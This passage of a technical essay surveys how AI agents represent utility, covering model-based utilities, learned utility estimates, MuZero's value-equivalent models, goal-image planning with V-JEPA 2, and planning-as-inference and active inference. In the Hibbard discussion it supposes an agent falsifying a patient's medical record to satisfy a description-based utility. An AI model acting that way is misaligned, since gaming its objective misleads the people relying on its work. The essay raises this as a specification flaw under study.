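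*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* uses a similar pair of hypotheses to show that some problems are impossible to learn, even when no action does irreversible damage. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history would hide this difficulty without changing the expected utility of any policy. In the mouse box, pulling left would be worth 0.8 and pulling right 0.2. An agent that knew which program was true would get 1 at every step in the original problem, so not knowing reduces its reward by 0.2 per step on average, forever. The rewritten problem doesn't count this loss, because even the better-informed agent has to score its actions as if it didn't know which program was true.

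The post proposes to rule out such utilities. It treats two states as the same if every course of action gives the same probabilities of observations in both, and it requires the same reward for both. The reward must also vary continuously, and a state equivalent to a lottery over other states must get the lottery's expected reward. For every reward function that meets these conditions, there is an experiment whose result is an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. Programs A and B count as the same world under this rule, so feeding the mouse cannot affect the utility.

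The rule doesn't require the agent to observe its reward. In one of the post's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a shuttered box by working levers on the outside. It can open the shutter to check the result, but that makes the machinery go out of control and ruin the paperclips, so the agent has to do most of its work without seeing inside. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that the usual assumption that rewards are always observable often doesn't hold in real problems.

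But the rule excludes some preferences that seem sensible. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a robot bodyguard that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot receives the same blank signal forever after its destruction, all the outcomes in which it is destroyed count as one state and get the same reward, whether or not the person survives. To give them different rewards, a designer must abandon the rule and lose the guarantee that the agent can learn to do well. That seems worth it for the bodyguard, and we can accept that the agent will never be able to check some of what its reward depends on, so long as someone has thought about the prior.

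### A description that fits nothing, or the wrong thing

The designer of a model-based utility function writes it before the agent has learned its model, so the function's description may not match the model. In Hibbard's first example, "the environment variable that is not observed" would refer to nothing if the model had only observed variables, and would be ambiguous if it had two unobserved ones. Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows it completely and can write the utility in terms of a finished model. In the physical world, the designer knows some of what the model will contain. If the designer knows nothing, the method can't work.

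He replies that designers of real machines do know a lot about the world and can describe a person by name, address, appearance and photographs, which gives the agent several ways to find a match. If it still finds none, it fails or keeps looking. He also argues that the rival views have the same problem. A designer who relies on rewards assumes that rewards from the environment will accurately indicate what the agent should do, which is already significant knowledge about the environment.

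The second reply seems right. The first covers only the safer kind of failure, in which the agent notices it has no match. Hibbard's illustration of a realistic utility function is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". A learned model might well represent both John Smith's body and his medical record, and a description built from names and documents could fit the record better. The agent would then have a reason to falsify the record. Its observations would stay accurate, because it would need to know what the record said. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm can match descriptions to parts of a model, but leaves open how.

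Sometimes a person's utility depends on something in their model that corresponds to nothing in the world. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of an AI helping a person who values the happiness of ghosts itself, not just the belief that ghosts are happy. According to the post, an AI that adopts the person's model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but the things the person values may not be defined in a better model. The same problem can arise within a single agent when it improves its own model and has to attach its old utility to the new one.

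The post's partial answer is that many human concepts do refer to something. "Tree" picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you about others. Even an alien with a completely different model of the world could recognise that pattern, because recognising it helps with prediction.

### Models chosen for their predictions

That answer relies on things being useful for prediction, but an agent's utility may depend on something that has little effect on its percepts. AIXI's weights and Hibbard's λ(h) both depend only on how short a model is and how well it predicts the agent's inputs, so a model can score well without including what the utility is about. *The Pointers Problem* makes the same objection to the usual definition of accuracy, which is how well a model predicts sense data. Here, accuracy would have to mean getting the hidden variables right.

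Suppose a robot should keep a closed cupboard stocked with food. One model tracks the contents of the cupboard. Another is 20 bits shorter and predicts that the camera is equally likely to see food or no food each time the door opens. The longer model starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's prior probability. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to what the camera sees at each opening, the ratio of its probability to the shorter model's grows by a factor of 1.8 each time, and it becomes the more probable model at the 24th opening. Until then, or forever if the door never opens, λ(h) is the shorter model, which contains no food for the utility to depend on.

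A mixture handles this case better because Mennen's agent keeps the longer program, at a millionth of the weight. If u gives every program without a cupboard the same utility whatever the robot does, those programs don't affect a choice that concerns only the food, so the longer program determines it. But if stocking the cupboard takes time away from tidying, which all the programs model, the food has almost no effect on the choice.

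A mixture can't help if none of its programs contains the true state of the world. AIXI's mixture includes only computable environments, which excludes any world that contains AIXI's own calculation. The mixture might still predict the agent's percepts very well. Mennen's u would then score approximate worlds that remained in the mixture because they matched the percepts, but their hidden parts need not resemble the real ones. Any limited agent in a world more complicated than itself is in a similar position.

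The designer can reduce the problem by giving the agent more to observe. With a camera inside the cupboard, for example, modelling the food would improve the agent's predictions. Most things people care about also affect the agent's observations eventually. Hibbard's dogs will come out of the kitchen at some point, and a model without them will predict badly when they do. But the person who went missing ten years ago may never affect another observation, in which case a model chosen for its predictions can leave that person out without predicting any worse.

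## The view that utility is a learned estimate

Hibbard's designer describes John Smith's health before the agent has learned a model, and relies on the learned model containing something that matches the description. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 and 2023 that nobody can write a utility function in advance for complicated goals in an open-ended world. In his view, an agent that plans has to learn its utility function from examples, much as it learns to recognise objects.

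### A score for futures nobody has seen

The futures a planner predicts don't come with rewards, so the planner needs a function that gives a sensible number to any future its model can produce, however strange. Millidge calls a built-in function that always does this a utility oracle. He thinks discussions of ideal agents usually assume an oracle and ignore how hard it would be to build.

In chess and Go, the rules define every position and determine who has won. Millidge contrasts these games with an agent that should fill as much of the universe as possible with paperclips. The output of its utility function is simply a number of paperclips, but the designer has to choose the input.

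Suppose the utility function takes the agent's observations as input. The designer then has to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like through the agent's sensors, and a function written for one set of sensors no longer works if the agent adds a sensor or switches one off for repairs. A third problem arises only if the function scores the latest observation alone. The agent then gets credit only for paperclips in view, so it would do best to stare at the ones it has instead of turning away to make more. A function of the whole history can avoid this by counting paperclips that are out of sight.

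Suppose instead that the input is the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world. This estimate can include unseen paperclips, and a new camera causes no problem as long as the agent learns to connect it to the same internal state. But the designer has to know which internal variables represent paperclips before training has produced those variables, and they may change as the agent keeps learning. Millidge thinks this is probably impossible to get right for a system far more capable than its designers.

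On this view, the agent estimates utility with a function u_θ(x), where x is a state and θ is a set of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The environment or people supply examples of states with their utilities, and training adjusts θ until the function fits them.

Millidge acknowledges that he can't prove his claim. Hibbard's proposal looks like a counterexample, because it uses an algorithm to match the designer's description to parts of the model. Millidge answers that if the agent learns this matching from examples, it has learned its utility function in a slightly more complicated way. That seems right, though the designer may still save a lot of work by writing part of the function by hand.

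The argument doesn't apply to AIXI, even though Millidge uses AIXI as his standard example of an agent with a fixed utility function. AIXI learns to predict its rewards, so the score it gives an imagined future is already a learned estimate. The argument does apply to Heinisch's and Mennen's versions of AIXI, in which a designer has to supply u.

If utility is learned, people can correct it after deployment by adding examples, but bad experience can also distort it. Millidge expects a learned utility to generalise about as well as the agent's other abilities, because the same kind of network learns both. This inference is the weakest step in the argument, since the agent may have far less data for learning utility. It can watch video all day, but human judgements of how good a situation is are scarce.

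### Direct and amortised optimisation

Millidge also distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. Direct optimisation works on the situation at hand. Given a situation s and a score Q(s, a) for each action a, it computes

a* = arg max(a) Q(s, a)

from scratch every time, as expectimax and UCT do. Amortised optimisation instead starts with a collection of situations and good actions for them, and fits a function f to the collection:

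φ* = arg min(φ) Σ(s, a*) L(f_φ(s), a*)

Here φ stands for the adjustable numbers in f, and L measures how far f's answer is from the good action. In a new situation the agent just evaluates f. Collecting the examples and fitting f takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over all later uses, hence the word "amortised".

A chess program that searches directly needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, and with unlimited computing time it finds the best move. An amortised player must first learn from perhaps millions of games, but can then suggest a move almost instantly. More computing only helps it summarise those games better, so it won't become a master if all of them are mediocre.

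Direct and amortised optimisation can both use a learned utility. Suppose a company has trained a network to score a language model's answers. It can optimise directly by generating a hundred answers to each question and sending the one with the highest score, or it can amortise the optimisation by training the language model until its first answer tends to score well. The network must score a wider range of cases under direct optimisation, because a planner needs scores for any future it can consider, while an amortised agent uses them only for cases that come up in training.

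### From written evaluations to learned values

The strongest game-playing programs combine the two methods. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched directly but could rarely reach the end of a game, so it used a hand-written evaluation function to score the positions where it stopped. The score was based on each side's pieces and on features of the position. AlphaGo, which beat leading Go professionals in 2016 and 2017, used a neural network to estimate the value of a position.

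AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Its tree search uses the true rules of the game and estimates the value of positions with a value network instead of UCT's random rollouts. The prior policy is trained to match the share of search visits each move received, and the value network is trained to predict the game's final result. Direct search therefore produces the training examples for the amortised networks, which then guide later searches.

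MuZero does without the rules. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three learned parts:

- a representation function turns the current observation into a latent state, which is a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning
- a dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and gives the next latent state and a predicted reward
- a prediction function takes a latent state and gives a prior policy and a value

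In training, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play and runs its model through the same actions for a few steps. It then compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted policies with the search's visit shares, and each predicted value with the target

r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ + γⁿ·v

where r₁ to rₙ are the next n real rewards and v is the value that the search found for the position after them. With n = 2, γ = 0.9, rewards of 0 and 1, and v = 5, the target is 0 + 0.9 + 4.05 = 4.95. Most of this comes from the program's own earlier estimate, and the real rewards correct that estimate only gradually, over many updates.

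Training never compares a predicted observation with a real one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the model's transitions have no target of their own, because only rewards, values and policies enter the training error.

### Value equivalence

Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this kind of model a theory in 2020. They fix a set of policies Π and a set V of functions v that give a number to each state. For a policy π in Π and a function v in V, the one-step Bellman update at a state s is

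E[ r + γ·v(s′) ]

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average when the agent follows π. Two models are value equivalent with respect to Π and V if they give the same update for every such π, v and s. The definition extends to updates over k steps. A later version, proper value equivalence, drops V and requires only that a model give every policy in Π its true value.

For example, suppose the left lever of a box always gives a reward of 0.2 and the right lever always gives 0.6. After each pull, a lamp on the box turns red or green at random. Model A describes this correctly, while in model B the lamp is always green. The table gives the values of three policies with γ = 0.9, starting with a green lamp.

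| Policy | Value in model A | Value in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 2 | 2 |
| Always pull right | 6 | 6 |
| Pull left after red, right after green | 4.2 | 6 |

If Π contains only the first two policies, the models agree on every value in question, although B is wrong about half of what the agent will see. Adding the third policy to Π rules B out. In general, as the *Survey* explains, the set of equivalent models shrinks as Π and V grow, until only the true model is left.

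He and colleagues report that a model with the right value for every deterministic policy is good enough for optimal planning. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Model B doesn't meet it, yet a planner that uses Model B still follows the best policy, which is to pull right every time. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also reports that a simplified version of MuZero's training error is an upper bound on how far its model is from proper value equivalence.

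A model trained this way avoids the problem of the closed cupboard, where a model chosen for its predictions could leave out the food. If the reward depends on the food, the model has to keep track of it. But the model may leave out anything that doesn't affect the reward. If the designer later decides that the lamp should be red, model B is useless, because no action in it turns the lamp red. Unlike AIXI's designer, MuZero's designer would have to retrain the model, because the old utility determined what went into it.

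### What MuZero's model gets right

Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's models are value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted rewards the model predicted with those the real game would give.

The models were very accurate for short sequences from the agent's own policy, but their errors grew steadily with sequence length, up to the longest tested (ten steps in the first two games and five in Breakout). So they weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

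The estimates were worse for unfamiliar behaviour. He and colleagues ranked all possible action sequences of eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other games by how likely the agent was to choose them. Errors were larger for less likely sequences. They also saved each agent at different stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits planning, since a search can't identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

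He and colleagues tested what the learned model contributes to planning by replacing the value network with random rollouts inside the model, then running the search with and without the prior policy. Without the prior policy, the learned model helped somewhat in Cart Pole, though far less than the true rules did, and the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior policy, planning did modestly better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout.

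The prior policy seems to help partly because it keeps the search among actions that are common in the model's training data and that the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller with the prior policy than without it. This gives a new reason for the penalty that Grill and colleagues found in AlphaZero's search, since staying close to the prior policy also limits the damage from a learned model's errors.

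With its value network in place, MuZero's search did substantially better than the prior policy alone throughout training, so these tests don't show that it plans badly overall. He and colleagues suspect that the model's main contribution is a richer way of representing values and policies. Their three games are small and involve no chance, but the results still show that training a model on rewards and values doesn't guarantee correct values for plans the agent has never tried.

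### Distance to a picture of the goal

Robots in ordinary rooms rarely receive a reward. One response is to learn a model from video and specify the goal with a photograph. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with V-JEPA 2-AC, a model developed at Meta. An encoder first learns from more than a million hours of video by predicting the representations of hidden parts of each clip. A second network then uses under 62 hours of robot video to learn how actions change the representation. The training uses no rewards and no labels indicating whether the robot succeeded.

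To choose an action, the program encodes the current camera image as z and the goal image as z_g. It then looks for the action sequence that minimises

‖P(a₁…a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where P gives the predicted representation after T steps, s is the position of the robot's gripper, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Each list has about 360,000 entries. The search is simpler than a tree search: it samples action sequences at random, keeps the best, samples new ones near them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

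Assran and colleagues tested the program on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Octo, the comparison system, learned to imitate human operators. The success rates are averages over ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
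| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but the program had help. For the longest tasks, which involved picking up an object and placing it, people gave the program two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with the object near its destination, and the program switched between them after a fixed number of steps. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

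The distance formula is written by hand, but it is applied in a space that the encoder learned from video, so what counts as close to the goal depends on what the encoder happened to learn. Several studies from 2026 examine how well this works, some with newer encoders such as the one described in *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026).

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners of this kind on sixteen simulated robot tasks. In one experiment they replaced the learned model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact, and scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. The planner, which looked five steps ahead, succeeded in 92 per cent of trials when the target was five steps away, but in only 41 per cent when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded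 in 40 per cent at twenty steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend the useful range either.

The distance serves both as the utility for comparing finished outcomes and as an estimate of value when the plan stops short of the goal. A small distance may be a reasonable sign of success, but it is a poor guide to how much work remains. To grasp an object, for example, the gripper may first have to move away from its final position. If the target is far off, good and bad plans may end about equally far from it.

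Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, found failures at both jobs. In a maze, they linked recorded images into a graph and counted the links between each image and the goal. At six links from the goal, the better of two neighbouring positions had the shorter estimated distance only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then had the planner aim at a recorded image a few links ahead on the shortest route, without retraining anything. For goals 200 steps away, success rose from 13 to 85 per cent. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) keeps the distant goal but scores plans by the length of the shortest route through such a graph. On the farthest goals in a two-room task, success rose from 27 to 95 per cent. Both methods repair the value, because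 they keep the final goal and improve the estimate of how far away it is.

The other failure is in the utility itself. In nine simulated tasks with objects, Sakib and colleagues found that moving only the robot's hand by 5 centimetres changed the score 2.6 to 14 times as much as misplacing only the object by the largest error the task allowed. A plan that puts the hand in the right place but leaves the object out of place can therefore score better than one that moves the object correctly. Even with exact simulation, the planner solved none of 72 trials when it aimed at the final picture. It solved 65 when it aimed at successive pictures from a recorded demonstration, because imitating the recorded hand movements also moved the object.

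The encoder's representation still contained the object's position, which a simple linear formula could read from it. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that information can be easy to extract yet barely affect the distance. This matters because the search ranks plans only by the distance, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out. To fix this, Hu and colleagues train the encoder so that its distances match differences in the parts of the state that matter for the task. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) keeps the encoder and the model fixed and learns the cost function instead.

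These results support Millidge's view that a simple handwritten score isn't enough, even when applied to a rich learned representation. But someone still has to specify what matters when utility is learned. Hu and colleagues' method works only if someone has identified the relevant parts of the state, such as the object's position and orientation.

### The final score or the estimate

Either the final result of the game or the value network's estimate of that result could count as AlphaZero's utility. If the network gives a position a high value but the program keeps losing from there, training lowers the estimate and does not change the result. A new scoring rule would give AlphaZero a different game to play, while a better network helps it play the same game better. The final result is therefore best called the utility, and the network's output an estimate of value.

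On this view, the network's estimate is AlphaZero's utility because it determines most of the moves. Suppose someone takes a fully trained AlphaZero, stops training it, and reverses the rules so that the side that would have lost now wins. Early in the game, no simulation reaches the end, so the program plays exactly as before and steers towards positions that its network learned to value under the old rules. Near the end, some simulations reach finished games and get the new score, while the others still get the old estimate, so the program's averages mix two incompatible goals. AlphaZero therefore maximises the final score only as long as training has kept the network in line with that score.

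MuZero's search uses only estimates, since even the rewards are predicted. Training corrects these predictions against the real rewards from the game, so the real rewards are still the standard for judging the estimates.

V-JEPA 2-AC receives no reward that could correct its measure of distance from the goal photograph, even if the arm ends up in the right place without the cup. The program's utility is the distance itself, and only the person who took the photograph wants the cup moved.

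A utility function learned from human examples is like MuZero's estimates as long as people keep supplying examples. It estimates their judgement, and they can correct it where it is wrong. Once they stop, the planner maximises whatever the function returns, including its errors, and a strong search may even favour plans that the function overrates.

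## The view that utility is a prediction the agent tries to make true

V-JEPA 2-AC picks robot arm movements that it predicts will produce the scene in a goal photograph. One could also treat the photograph itself as a prediction. If it shows a cup on a shelf, the robot expects to see the cup there and moves its arm to make that happen. On this view, wanting an outcome means giving it a high probability, and an agent can choose its actions with the same methods it uses to work out what is happening around it.

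Two lines of research develop this idea. Planning as inference starts with an ordinary reward and converts it into a probability of success. Active inference, a theory of brains and artificial agents associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts with a probability distribution over the outcomes the agent prefers.

### Treating success as something observed

A doctor who sees a rash reasons backwards to its likely cause. An agent can plan in the same way, by supposing that it has succeeded and asking which actions probably led there. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a true-or-false variable O to every time step, where "true" means that the step was a success. Its probability depends on the reward r for taking action a in state s:

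P(O is true | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. The designer can arrange this by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward, which doesn't affect the agent's choices.

The agent then supposes that every step was a success. Each trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, now has a probability proportional to

P(trajectory) · exp(total reward)

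If the environment is deterministic, the first factor is the same for every trajectory that can happen, so the trajectory with the highest reward is the most probable. Each one-unit drop in reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less probable.

To find a policy, the agent works backwards from the last step and calculates the probability that everything from a given point on will succeed. The logarithms of these probabilities behave like values. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, the value of the state is, up to a constant,

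V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

This is close to the maximum that expectimax would use. For two actions with values of 10 and 5, it gives 10.007. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). In a deterministic environment, this policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across actions. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number makes the entropy negligible by comparison.

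The view is attractive partly because Levine's construction lets researchers plan using the many approximate methods statisticians have developed for inference in complicated models.

### An agent that counts on luck

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the safe action.

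An agent that conditions on success scores an action by the logarithm of its average exponentiated reward. The safe action scores 1. The gamble scores

ln(0.1 · e⁵ + 0.9 · e⁰) ≈ 2.76

If both actions were equally likely beforehand, the agent gambles 85 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5 from every reward gives actual probabilities of success, about 0.018 for the safe action and 0.106 for the gamble. So if all the agent knows is that it succeeded, it probably gambled.

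The agent goes wrong because supposing success also changes its beliefs about luck. Given that it gambled and succeeded, it thinks the gamble paid off with probability 0.94, although the true chance is 0.1. A standard identity shows how this produces the score. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for any others, then

ln E_p[exp(r)] = max_q { E_q[r] − KL(q, p) }

where E_p and E_q are averages under p and q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared as a penalty in AlphaZero's search. In the gamble, the best q is the one with a 0.94 chance of winning. It gives an average reward of 4.71 and a penalty of 1.96 for departing from the truth, which leaves 2.76. Levine describes such an agent as assuming that it can influence the environment's dynamics, at a price.

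He repairs this by holding the dynamics fixed. The agent may revise its beliefs about its own actions, but must keep the probabilities its model gives to the environment's responses. The value of an action is then its reward plus the ordinary average of the values that follow, so the gamble scores 0.5 and the safe action scores 1. The agent still chooses at random, taking the safe action 62 per cent of the time, or 99 per cent if all rewards are ten times larger.

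The original agent does maximise expected utility if its utility function is taken to be exp(r). Santos and colleagues similarly used an exponential of total cost to make a search avoid risk. But a designer who chose r because its average was what mattered gets an agent with a different goal. The repair also complicates the theory, because success can no longer be treated like any other observation. The agent must not draw the conclusions about luck that a real observation would support. Levine shows that the repaired method is still a recognised kind of approximate inference, but finds the departure from the simpler framework a bit unsatisfying.

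### What type of inference counts as planning

Researchers have used the term "planning as inference" for several different calculations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) puts them into one framework and shows that they can give different answers.

For example, suppose a task ends in either success or failure, and the agent starts by choosing A, B or C.

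- A leads to a room where a lamp turns red or blue with equal probability, and the agent then presses one of ten buttons. One button succeeds if the lamp is red and a different one if it is blue.
- B succeeds with probability 0.8, through eight different chains of events that each have probability 0.1.
- C succeeds with probability 0.6, through a single chain of events.

| Type of inference | What it calculates | A | B | C | Choice |
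|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable trajectory | The likeliest single combination of actions and events that succeeds | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | C |
| Marginal MAP | The chance of success under the best fixed sequence of actions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | B |
| Marginal inference | The chance of success if later actions are random | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Usually B |
| Planning inference | The chance of success under the best policy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |

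The search for the most probable trajectory undervalues B because it doesn't add up the different ways in which B can succeed. Marginal MAP ("maximum a posteriori") adds them up but fixes the choice of button before the lamp lights up. Marginal inference undervalues A because most buttons fail, even though the agent would know which one to press. Only planning inference accounts for the agent seeing the lamp and responding to it.

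If the environment is deterministic and the agent knows the starting state, each sequence of actions has only one outcome. The agent has no chance outcomes to sum over and no need to adapt its plan to what happens, so the most probable trajectory, marginal MAP and planning inference agree. Marginal inference can still give the wrong values, but in a task whose only outcomes are success and failure, it selects actions that can lead to success.

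Even planning inference doesn't automatically maximise expected reward. It scores the best policy by

(1/λ) · ln E[exp(λR)]

where R is the total reward and λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent seeks risk. In the table this makes no difference, because with only two possible results a higher chance of success always gives a higher score. The earlier choice between a gamble and a safe action has three possible payments. With λ = 1, planning inference gives the gamble a score of 2.76, just as before. With λ = 0.1 the score is 0.63, and it approaches the true average of 0.5 as λ goes to zero. The agent switches to the safe action at a λ of about 0.3. Planning inference therefore corrects how the agent treats its own later choices, but the exponential is a separate problem.

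Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the methods on 5,000 random problems that were small enough to solve exactly. In very random environments, an approximate version of planning inference chose better actions than exact versions of the other methods. In nearly deterministic environments, finding the most probable trajectory exactly worked better, because the approximation did more harm than using the wrong type of inference. The researchers also built a problem in which the agent could give up reward to change its environment so that it needed to react less to events. Their planner didn't make the change and received a reward of 1. A planner based on marginal MAP made the change, because it couldn't plan to respond to events, and received 0.33.

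### Sequence models that aim for a high return

Some agents that learn from recordings of past behaviour make the same mistake without using exponentials. A Decision Transformer is a neural network that learns to predict the next action in a recording from the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it, one gives it a high total reward as input and carries out the action it predicts. In effect, the network predicts what agents did when things turned out that well.

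*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this can fail even with unlimited data. In its example, the recordings contain three actions in equal numbers. One, the safe action, always returns 1. Another, a gamble, returns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The third never returns 1. Two thirds of the recordings with a return of 1 therefore contain the safe action, and one third contain the gamble. An agent that asks for a return of 1 copies these proportions and gets −0.17 on average.

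They also prove that, given enough data and a large enough network, the agent reliably reaches a target if and only if learning that a run reached it would not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. A return of 1 fails this test because it is evidence that the gamble paid off.

Their repair, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was. It then labels every recording with its group's average return and sets a high average as the target. In the example, the gamble is labeled −2.5 and the safe action 1, so an agent given a target of 1 takes the safe action. The table compares each method's best performance, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible expected return.

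| Task | Asking for a high return | Asking for a high average (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues point out that most standard tests for such agents are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem.

### Preferences as a probability distribution

In active inference, the agent starts from a preference distribution C instead of a reward. C gives high probabilities to the observations the agent wants, and the utility of an observation o is ln C(o). If C gives a warm room a probability of 0.8 and a cold room 0.2, their utilities are −0.22 and −1.61.

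An agent that used C as its only forecast would expect the room to be warm whatever it did. The agent therefore needs a second distribution, Q, for what its model predicts under each plan. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* explains that the optimistic belief is about the agent's own behaviour. Agents believe they will pursue policies that lead to their goals, and they then act on that belief.

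The agent scores a plan π by its expected free energy, and lower is better:

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π), Q(s | π))]

Here s is the hidden state of the world, o is a future observation, and the averages are over what Q predicts. The name comes from variational free energy, a quantity that approximate Bayesian methods minimise to fit beliefs to observations already received. Expected free energy extends the idea to future observations.

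E[ln C(o)], the plan's extrinsic value, is ordinary expected utility with ln C as the utility function. The average divergence is the plan's epistemic value, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the lever box, an action that reveals which is true has an epistemic value of 0.50. *Planning and navigation as active inference* adds a similar term, called novelty, for learning about the model's fixed features.

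Some versions define preferences over hidden states instead. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write expected free energy as

G(π) = KL(Q(s | π), C(s)) + E[H(o | s)]

The first term, "risk", is the divergence from the preferred states. The second, "ambiguity", is the average entropy H of the observations that a state produces, so the agent avoids states in which its senses give it little information. Whether the agent's preferences are over observations or states matters here for the same reason as it did for the robot that could tape a picture over its camera. As Da Costa and colleagues note, the agent can also update C as it learns, so its preferences may change along with its model.

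### The case for a single currency

Supporters of active inference argue that an agent should not need separate quantities for what it wants and what it wants to know. Expected free energy measures both in units of log probability, so the agent can add them. According to *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, this gives the right balance between exploring and exploiting. In a new setting, the agent typically explores until it has resolved most of its uncertainty, and the value of exploring falls as it learns. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes the sum as combining two established theories, Bayesian decision theory for choosing well and optimal experimental design for learning efficiently.

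Some of these papers also object to utility itself. *Regimes of Expectations* argues that utility-based accounts of human choice overlook the intrinsic value of resolving uncertainty. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* argues that using value functions to explain where preferences come from is circular, because optimal behaviour is whatever leads to valuable outcomes, and the value function is defined as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. *What is value* describes how prior beliefs could replace cost functions.

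The complaint about uncertainty does not apply to every agent that maximises expected utility. AIXI has no separate term for information, but it pulls an unfamiliar lever when the result would improve its later choices. Expected free energy also rewards information that the agent can never use. This may describe people better, as Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open even in experiments where participants are told to maximise reward. It may also help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead and would otherwise miss the later benefits of an experiment. But it departs from the goal of a designer who cares only about reward.

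A common unit also leaves open how much reward counts relative to epistemic value. To give an active inference agent a reward function R, Da Costa and colleagues set C proportional to exp(βR), where β is a positive number. Suppose that on its last step an agent can either collect a reward of 1 or collect 0.7 and learn something with an epistemic value of 0.5. With β = 1 it chooses to learn, since 0.7 + 0.5 is more than 1. With β = 10 it takes the larger reward, since 10 is more than 7 + 0.5. Someone still has to choose β, just as they would have to choose the size of a separate curiosity bonus.

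The circularity objection has some force against theories of the brain that assume a value function without explaining its origin. But a preference distribution needs an origin too. Evolution might supply it for an animal, but a robot's designer has to write C or provide the data from which the robot learns it. A designer who can write C can also write ln C and call it a utility function.

### When active inference maximises reward

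An active inference agent does not overestimate its chance of winning the gamble, because it makes its predictions with Q and does not alter the dynamics. If it observes the payment directly, the epistemic value of the gamble is the entropy of its result, 0.33. With β = 1, the gamble scores 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the safe action scores 1, so the agent takes the safe action. If β is below about 0.65, it gambles. It still predicts that it will probably lose, but it accepts a lower expected reward for the sake of an uncertain result, much like the knowledge-seeking agent that might settle for watching coin flips.

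Da Costa and colleagues work out when active inference selects the actions that maximise expected reward. Their results require that

- the agent knows the environment's dynamics and the reward function
- its inferences about hidden states are exact
- β goes to infinity, so that reward outweighs everything else

Among plans with equal expected reward, the agent then prefers those that leave the future state most open and, if it can't see the state directly, those that give informative observations.

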